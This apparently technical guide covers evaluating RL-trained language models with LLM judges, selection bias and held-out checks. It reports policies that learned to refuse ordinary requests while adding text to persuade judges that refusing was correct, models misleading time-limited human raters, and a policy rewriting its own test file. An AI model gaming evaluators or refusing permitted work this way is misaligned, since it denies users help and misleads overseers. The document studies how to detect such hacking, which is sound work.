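When the training judge has learned from the reference judge, both scores can rise while the policy gets worse. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this in an experiment on judges that reason before giving a score (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They had it score responses from 0 to 9 and used the resulting 164,000 or so examples to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family.

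The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and score, a step known as distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's.

Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on about 117,000 prompts that the judges hadn't trained on. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

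With non-reasoning judges, the training and gold scores decoupled in the ordinary way. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the gold score's peak and delayed its fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

With reasoning judges, the training score also came close to the maximum, but the gold score kept rising. It climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A developer who tracked the gap between the two judges' scores would have called these runs a success.

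Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The outputs were useless, and all of them refused ordinary requests and added text intended to convince a judge that refusing was correct. The researchers tried to counter this by rewriting the gold judge's instructions several times, but failed.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Liu and colleagues tested two Llama policies on it, one trained with a judge that scores single answers and one with a judge that compares pairs:

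| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B, trained with a single-answer reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The pairwise policy also earned its scores with text aimed at the judge. GPT-4.1 seemed to be a good held-out evaluator because its scores weren't used in training and it used a different format and different prompts. However, it has the same developer as the gold judge, so the two may share training data. The benchmark results don't show whether a judge from another company would also have given this text high scores. The two policies that started from Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, so not every policy learned such an effective strategy.

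Distillation seems to have been crucial. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. On ordinary responses, the 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the gold judge almost as well as the distilled one (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect). But policies trained with the undistilled judges showed the usual decoupling, scoring high in training and poorly with the gold judge.

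Imitating the gold judge's reasoning may have given the small judge the same weaknesses, so that any text that fooled one also fooled the other. Or the small judge may have been harder to fool, and training continued until the policy found a trick that worked on strong judges in general. Two results fit the second explanation somewhat better. The policy also succeeded against GPT-4.1, and judges that had learned from shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, produced policies with lower gold scores on average. But those judges had also seen less of the gold judge's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

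### Confident claims and surface cues

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found an error common to seven judges from several vendors. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers made small edits that either widened the claim's scope, for instance from one river basin to all basins, or made it more confident, for instance by removing "may". All seven judges responded less often to added confidence than to wider scope, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. If a policy learned to drop its hedges, switching from one of these judges to another would be a poor way to detect the change.

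Human preference data can also contain errors that many evaluators learn. Chen and colleagues tested simple predictors that read only a response's surface form, such as its length and layout. The predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. Splitting the preference data in half can't reveal this kind of bias.

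Removing one cue from a benchmark can create another. To stop long answers from winning, RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, required the preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer was then right for 59.7% of pairs.

### Human raters who lack time or information

People can share errors with a reward model too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The first model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one trained on human ratings of such arguments and the other on general chat preferences. The second model was rewarded if its code passed a problem's two easiest tests.

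Raters then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten minutes for a program, without knowing whether it came from the tuned or untuned model. They approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the tuned model's outputs, although these were barely more often correct. To measure how misleading the errors were, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that both versions got wrong. With the general reward model, the share of wrong story answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points.

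The programming experiment also shows that human raters can make errors very similar to those of an automatic reward. The raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with passing the two easy tests (0.59) than with passing the full set (0.49). Raters wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they were checking much the same things as the reward. The tuned policy learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed the raters' tests, and its code was harder to read.

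*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) argued that bugs in the code may explain much of this. In the story experiments, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. In the paper's reproduction, the policy chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

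Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no reward hacking. When they went back to shortening the policy's stories and withholding them from the reward model, while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the different prompting must also have made a difference.

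They tested only the general reward model on the story questions and didn't repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to check. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check everything either. But their paper doesn't mention these limits, and it presents the setup as standard practice.

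The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training on human preferences teaches models to mislead people, but the raters still accepted more wrong answers from the tuned model. The reward model couldn't see the story, and the raters had three minutes for a text that takes most people more than ten to read. Both therefore had to rely heavily on how convincing the argument sounded. Raters in that position are a poor check on such a reward model, even though they are human.

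### Checks against facts, tests and experts

Running code against tests is the simplest check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Wen and colleagues used programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and the full set exposed errors that the two easy tests and the raters missed. Held-out tests should cover cases that the reward doesn't, and the policy must not be able to change them, since the puzzle-solving policy in an earlier experiment learned to rewrite its own test file.

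For factual writing, a developer can use questions with settled answers, or take a random sample of the policy's claims and look each one up. For the stories, the correct answers came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. Neither method measures style or usefulness, but a fluent argument can't change the result.

Where quality is a matter of judgement, the best available check is expert raters who have enough time, can access the sources, and don't know which checkpoint wrote each answer. Wen and colleagues also never showed a rater the same question twice and paid more for correct verdicts, and both practices are worth copying. Mixing in answers already known to be wrong shows how often raters are misled, provided those answers come from the current policy.

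Expert ratings can also correct a cheaper judge. If the judge never rejects a good answer, accepts a share s of all answers and wrongly accepts a share f of the bad ones, the share of good answers is

q = (s − f) / (1 − f).

In the example at the start of this section, the correlated held-out judge accepts 90% of answers after training. The formula gives 87.5% good answers with the old error rate of 20%, but gives the true figure of 50% with the current error rate of 80%. The developer therefore has to remeasure the judge's errors on text from each new checkpoint.

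Even then, a judge that accepts many bad answers is of little use. If experts check 200 answers and find 100 of them bad, the standard error of the corrected figure is about 10 percentage points, mostly because f is uncertain. Counting the good answers among the 200, without using the judge, gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

### Controlled edits

Developers can also edit a response and have the same evaluator score it again. Turning a list into a paragraph with the same content should barely change the accuracy score, but replacing a correct date with a wrong one should lower it.

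Chen and colleagues argue that a test needs both edits that should change a judge's verdict and edits that shouldn't. They define S as the probability that the verdict stays the same when it should, and R as the probability that it changes when it should. A judge that gives every response the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0. To compare all seven judges at an S of at least 0.90, they asked each for a graded score and chose the cut-off between verdicts themselves. On average, S was 0.945 but R was only 0.319. The judges would have passed a test of robustness to formatting while missing about two-thirds of the changes in meaning.

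Whether an edit affects only form depends on what the judge is grading. Making a text less formal should not change a verdict on accuracy, but it can change a verdict on tone. Chen and colleagues therefore had human annotators decide which edits should change the verdict, because using another model would have brought back the problem of shared errors.

An obvious edit for the policy that learned to address its judges is to delete everything from its outputs except the reply to the user. Liu and colleagues changed the judges' instructions instead of the outputs, so it is unclear how well this edit would have worked. But judges should be unlikely to give a high score to a bare refusal to write a harmless essay.

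Akter and colleagues turned controlled edits into a monitor for training, the *Evaluator Stress Test*. For each response, it makes five versions with a different format, such as bullet points in place of paragraphs, and keeps the length within 5%. It makes five more versions that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. Let Δ_form and Δ_content be the average amounts by which the judge's score drops after each kind of edit. The test flags a response as likely reward hacking if

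G = Δ_form / (Δ_form + Δ_content + ε)

exceeds a threshold, which they set at about 0.6 using human labels. The small constant ε is there to avoid division by zero. In one of their examples, a clear and concise summary lost 0.08 from the format edits and 0.15 from the content edits, so G was 0.35. In another, repetitive text with many headers and bullet points lost 0.31 from the format edits and gained 0.12 from the content edits, which gives a G of about 1.6. Akter and colleagues say that G lies between 0 and 1, but that holds only if neither kind of edit raises the score.

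The full system combines this test with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and one that looks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. On the 1,200 labelled examples, Akter and colleagues report an overall *precision* (the share of flagged examples that were hacks) of 74.2% and a *recall* (the share of hacks flagged) of 78.6%. These figures can't be averages over the eight combinations of task and judge, because they are identical to the best combination's results and the other seven are all lower. Another table gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system, which fits the eight results much better.

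At those lower figures, and if 17.1% of the examples are hacks, the system would catch about 154 of 205 hacks and raise about 61 false alarms. Without the controlled edits, its F1 falls from 0.734 to 0.694, so the edits help, but much of its performance comes from the other two detectors. The system usually flagged a problem three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline in quality.

The content edits are a weak point. Akter and colleagues automatically check that both kinds of edit preserve the original meaning. A paraphrase that passes shouldn't change a good judge's score, so Δ_content may measure sensitivity to wording more than to substance. By Chen and colleagues' standard, a content edit should change the correct verdict, for example by introducing a wrong date.

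Akter and colleagues tested only judges that stay fixed during training, so their results don't cover discriminators that developers keep updating. Controlled edits of format also miss hacks that don't depend on format. The stress test alone caught between 11.7% and 18.3% of confident false statements, flattering agreement and invented citations. The detector that compares the judge with human ratings caught 67% to 71%, but it depends on raters who aren't fooled themselves and who look up citations to check that they exist.

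## Reusing evaluators and combining their verdicts

An evaluator stays held out only while nobody acts on its scores. It is no longer held out once developers use it to keep the checkpoint with the highest reference score, raise the KL penalty because outputs scored poorly on a new classifier, or publish only the runs that a second judge scored highly. Selecting policies by score is a mild form of optimisation, much like best-of-n sampling, and introduces a similar bias.

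### Twenty equal checkpoints

Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints that all have a true score of 60, and the evaluator measures each one with independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The largest of 20 standard normal draws averages 1.87, so the top checkpoint's measured score will average about 1.87 × 1.5 = 2.8 points above 60. With five checkpoints the excess is 1.7 points, and with 100 it is 3.8.

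Scoring all the checkpoints on the same prompts reduces the bias, because an easy set of prompts raises every score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves to 1.4 points. Choosing the top scorer can also be worthwhile when the checkpoints really differ. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner of 20 leads the average by about 4 points. Half of that lead is real and the other half is error, so the winner's score is still too high to report.

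Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 training runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions but by only 0.05 on the other half, so keeping the final checkpoint would have been about as good. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, though, and reinforcement learning can do much more damage late in a run. In the science runs of Yang and colleagues, where the reference score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, picking an earlier checkpoint would clearly have helped. Selection can also work with few prompts when the checkpoints differ enough. In *Scoring What Matters* (2026), the checkpoint chosen on 64 prompts also looked best on 64 other prompts in 71 of 72 cases.

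Public rankings have the same bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck adds 0.9 points to the leading score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

Selective publication works the same way. If a useless training method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, ten runs have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. Readers who see only the passing run can't tell it was one of ten.

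New prompts remove this kind of luck but not the evaluator's own errors. *PragReST* (2026) chooses among checkpoints by their training reward on 100 unseen examples for each type of question, then reports results on separate benchmarks. This is a sensible precaution because selection may favour the checkpoint that best exploits the judge. If a judge overrates 20 equally good checkpoints by amounts that vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner again looks 2.8 points too good, and the same judge will overrate it by just as much on new prompts. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses one judge for training, validation and checkpoint selection. Its validation curve is evidence that the gains carry over to new prompts, but the paper acknowledges that it has not yet measured agreement with other judges or with people.

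### One evaluator to choose, another to report

The usual remedy is to choose a checkpoint with one evaluator and set of prompts, fix that choice, and report the score from another evaluator on other prompts. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) splits its examples this way, with 150 for choosing the checkpoint and 945 for the final report. However, splitting 1,000 prompts in half makes both measurements about 1.4 times as noisy as using all of them, so the developer chooses less reliably and reports a wider interval around the score.

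The developer should make the split before seeing any results. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which compares ways of checking a model's answers, split its data in half after its authors had seen the overall results. It therefore calls the second half a post hoc check and gives more weight to a new task added after every design choice was fixed.

A single split can also mislead by chance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) studies prompts tuned on benchmark questions. Its procedure freezes a shortlist of candidates and splits the evaluation questions at random ten times, each time weighting the candidates by their scores on one half and averaging their results on the other. Compared with this procedure's long-run average, the winner's reported score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average. But the weights are nearly equal, since a candidate scoring five points higher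 gets only about 5% more weight. The long-run average is therefore close to the average candidate's score, and part of the gap may be the winner's real advantage.

Researchers can also correct the winner's score without new prompts. Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of the tasks, find the winner on each sample, and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on all the tasks. They scale the average excess down to account for the larger number of tasks in the full set, then subtract it from the winner's score. In tests that used half of the tasks to choose the winner and half to check its score, this reduced the average error in that score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The correction takes little extra work, but it can't remove a bias in the evaluator.

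An evaluator that has influenced a choice should be retired from reporting, but it can still be used to make choices during development. Switching to a new evaluator for reports interrupts the record of scores over time, so the developer should run both evaluators on a few old checkpoints to see how their scales compare. New prompts need new reference text, and new labels need paid raters, who are usually the largest expense.

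### Fewer looks

Limiting how often anyone consults the held-out evaluator is a less expensive way to reduce false rankings. In a simulation in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), six equally good models accumulated test results while an observer checked the ranking 200 times. Methods designed for a single check, with a 5% error rate, wrongly ranked some models above others in 30% to 51% of runs. The same methods erred in less than 4% of runs when the observer made only one planned check. A method that allows for continual monitoring erred in 1.6% of the monitored runs.

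If the developer plans only a few looks, dividing the error rate among them is enough. Suppose a judge compares 500 pairs of stories, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the tuned policy is better. The policy needs a win rate of about 53.7% with one look and 55.2% with five looks at 1% each, so small improvements become harder to confirm.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) instead keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. The method assumes that the model's behaviour doesn't change during the evaluation. It can therefore reduce the number of samples needed to test a frozen checkpoint, but it doesn't justify monitoring a policy that is still changing and stopping when the results look good.

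### The reusable holdout

When new prompts are too expensive, a developer can restrict what each look reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm for this, called Thresholdout. Applied to a policy, each query asks for a checkpoint's average score from the reference judge, on a scale from 0 to 1:

1. Calculate the average on the training prompts and on the hidden holdout prompts.
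2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added to the threshold, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average with random noise added, and deduct one from a budget B.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

While scores carry over to the holdout prompts, the developer learns almost nothing about those prompts and so can't fit later choices to them.

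Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with a random label and 10,000 random attributes, then kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. When they accessed the holdout set only through Thresholdout, this overfitting essentially disappeared.

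They prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true average. The proof assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from one distribution, that each query is an average of values between 0 and 1, and that nobody sees the holdout set in any other way. The guarantee no longer holds once the training averages for B queries have been wrong by more than half the tolerance.

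The proof requires far more holdout prompts than a story-writing project could collect. For 20 queries, a tolerance of five percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 4.5 million. Using new prompts for every query would give the same guarantee with about 1,340 per query, or 27,000 in all. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) later derived confidence bounds for Thresholdout, but at the experiment's threshold of 0.04, the 95% bound on the error is at least 18 percentage points.

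The guarantee also covers only sampling error from the choice of prompts. If the judge overrates long answers, it does so on both training and holdout prompts, so the two averages agree and Thresholdout returns the inflated score.

A simpler method from the same paper, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no. Suppose any bad checkpoint has at most a 0.1% chance of passing on a random set of prompts, and the developer stops at the first pass. Then a bad checkpoint submitted twentieth has at most a 2.1% chance of passing, even if earlier answers influenced the developer's choice of it. A team can get much of this benefit by having someone outside the project hold the evaluator and return only "pass" or "fail".

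### A fixed classifier and a retrained one

A classifier trained once and applied to every checkpoint supports comparisons over time, because any change in its score comes from the policy's text. But it measures only the differences it learned at the start. A classifier retrained for each checkpoint can find new failures, though its accuracy also varies with the random seed and with how easy the remaining differences are to learn.

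In the earlier example, a fixed classifier trained before RL correctly shows that the policy has stopped overusing bulleted lists, but only a retrained classifier detects the policy's new habit of ending with a question.

Applying the last checkpoint's fresh classifier to earlier checkpoints is also useful. In this example, that classifier relies on closing questions, so its accuracy is 55% on text from before RL and 75% on the final text. Its accuracy on the checkpoints in between shows when the habit developed, which neither of the other classifiers would reveal.

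A judge's error rates can change even when its weights are fixed. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, people checked images from two methods. The judge had accepted 40.9% of the wrong images from a method that picks the best of 16 samples, but only 6.7% of the wrong images from a model tuned by RL. Comparing the methods by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been unfair to the tuned model.

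### Three results together

In the table below, the fresh classifier "improves" if the policy's text becomes harder to tell from the references. "No" means the confidence interval rules out the smallest improvement worth having. If the interval is too wide to rule that out, the next step is to collect more texts.

| In-loop score improves | Fresh classifier improves | Quality score improves | Likely explanations | Next test |
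|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Real progress, or an error that all three share | Expert ratings of a random sample |
| Yes | Yes | No | The policy copied the references' style but not their merits, or the judge prefers machine text | Have the judge compare the references with the original policy's text |
| Yes | No | Yes | A conspicuous but harmless habit, or a habit that the judge wrongly rewards | Identify the habit, edit it out and rerun both evaluators |
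| Yes | No | No | Reward hacking, or an outdated discriminator | Score the in-loop discriminator on the same texts, then train a fresh head |
| No | Yes | Yes | The discriminator improved along with the policy, which hid the progress | Score old and new checkpoints with one frozen copy of it |
| No | Yes | No | Shorter or blander text that gives the classifier less evidence | Match lengths and check the classifier's learning curve |
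| No | No | Yes | Another part of the reward improved quality, or the judge is biased | Retrain without that part, and have experts compare the results |
| No | No | No | Training had little effect, or did harm | Check for falling scores, and whether rewards differ within each group of responses |

The first column is usually the least informative, because the optimiser raises the in-loop score by design. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, the fooling rate rose in all 12 combinations of domain and random seed.

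### A run from plan to verdict

The following run is invented, but its plan borrows from two real studies. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tests safety judges as rewards. It fixes the judge's questions before training and passes a run only if the whole 95% interval for the change in a measure of harm lies below zero. Two people also label 200 responses from the last 50 training steps. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) recorded their predictions before training of which flaw in a judge each policy would exploit first. They also defined exploitation in advance, as a rise of at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations, and validated their hidden answer checker against 200 hand-labelled responses.

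In the invented run, a developer wants a policy to write stories more like those in a collection of magazine fiction. The reward combines judge A with a discriminator that reads the first 800 tokens of each story. Before RL begins, the developer writes down this plan:

- Judge B will choose among five checkpoints, using 200 prompts.
- Judge C and a set of fresh classifiers will test the chosen checkpoint once, on 500 other prompts, each with a new human story.
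- For resemblance, the share of pairs in which the fresh classifiers rank the human story first must fall by at least five points, with the whole 95% interval above zero.
- For quality, judge C must prefer the tuned policy's stories to those from before RL, with the whole 95% interval above 50%.
- If both criteria pass, the policy ships. If quality fails, it doesn't. If only resemblance fails, two editors will compare 200 random pairs without knowing which policy wrote which story, and their verdict will replace judge C's.

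Step 400 has the highest win rate under judge B, at 64% against the pre-RL policy. The standard error is about 3.4 points, so the top scorer among five equally good checkpoints could easily land four points above its true win rate. The developer therefore uses the 64% only to choose a checkpoint.

The final test gives these results, with the fresh classifiers' verdict decided by a majority of five seeds:

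| Measure on the 500 test prompts | Before RL | After RL | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-loop discriminator ranks the human story first | 88% | 54% | | No criterion |
| Fresh classifiers rank the human story first | 93% | 91% | Fall of −0.8 to 4.8 points | Fail |
| Judge C prefers the tuned policy's story | | 58% | 53.7% to 62.3% | Pass |

The in-loop and quality scores improved, but the fresh classifiers still identify the policy's text almost as easily as before. According to the third row of the outcome table, the policy has an obvious habit, and the question is whether judge C is right to ignore or reward it.

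The developer reads the 30 policy stories in the fresh classifiers' training data that those classifiers scored lowest. Many end with a paragraph that explains the story's lesson. On 200 further prompts, 71% of the tuned policy's stories end this way, compared with 12% before RL and 8% of the human stories. Most of the stories are longer than 800 tokens, so the discriminator's input didn't include their endings. Judge A's input did include them, and it may have rewarded stories for explaining their lesson.

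The developer then deletes the last paragraph of every story, including the human ones, retrains the classifiers and reruns judge C. The classifiers rank the human story first in 92% of pairs before RL and 78% after, a fall of 14 points (interval about 10 to 18). Judge C prefers the tuned policy in 251 of 500 pairs, which is no better than chance. The rest of the text became more human, but judge C's preference seems to have depended on the endings.

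This doesn't prove that the endings are bad, since some readers may like a stated lesson. The editors, who read the complete stories, prefer the tuned policy's stories in only 86 of 200 pairs (43%, with an interval of 36.1% to 49.9%). Under the plan, the policy therefore fails on quality and doesn't ship.

The developer decides to retrain instead of abandoning the project, because the rest of the text improved and the cause looks fixable. Showing the discriminator whole stories might make it rely on their length, so the new version reads the first 600 and last 200 tokens of each story. The developer also removes the preference for explained lessons from judge A's instructions.

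The second run needs another 500 prompts with new human stories, newly trained classifiers and a new final judge, because the developer made the changes in response to results on the old ones. Judge C can now help choose checkpoints. The developer should still count the closing lessons, but a lower count would be weak evidence of better writing after a change made specifically to reduce it. The developer also decides in advance to keep the original policy if the second run fails.

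### What to disclose

A reader needs enough information to work out how much selection lies behind the final score:

- the role of every model, including teachers, training judges, selection judges and final judges, and any developer, backbone or training data they share;
- the number of runs, settings and checkpoints compared, and which evaluator scored them;
- the criteria, when the developer fixed them, and every departure from them;
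- results for the starting, chosen and last checkpoints on the same prompts, with intervals;
- the fresh classifier's training size, learning curve, seeds and control results, and the in-loop discriminator's accuracy on the same texts;
- failed runs and follow-up tests, with a random sample of the policy's texts.

*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes its judges' roles clearly. DeepSeek-V4-flash supplied the reward, and a panel of DeepSeek-V4-pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-max gave the final scores by majority vote. The paper discloses that V4-pro had also been a teacher, and notes that its vote alone can't decide an item. The reward judge and the panel have no model in common, as the paper says, but V4-flash and V4-pro come from the same developer and may share errors.

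Disclosure matters most when developers depart from their plan, because it lets readers decide how far to discount the scores. The report on *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, describes a checkpoint-selection rule that its developers fixed before their pilot runs. No checkpoint met the rule, so they waived one requirement, about how the model identifies itself, and they say that the released model still fails it. They list five departures from their plans, including using 100 sealed prompts instead of 200, and state that their development results are not independent tests.

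Papers should also mention their development runs. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discloses that its authors tried different KL penalties, response lengths and checkpoints before choosing the comparison they report. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which studies models that edit clothing in photographs, says that it reports the checkpoint from iteration 60 because performance declined afterwards. That is a reasonable choice of model, but readers should keep in mind that the checkpoint was selected, and they would learn more if the paper also reported the final checkpoint's score.
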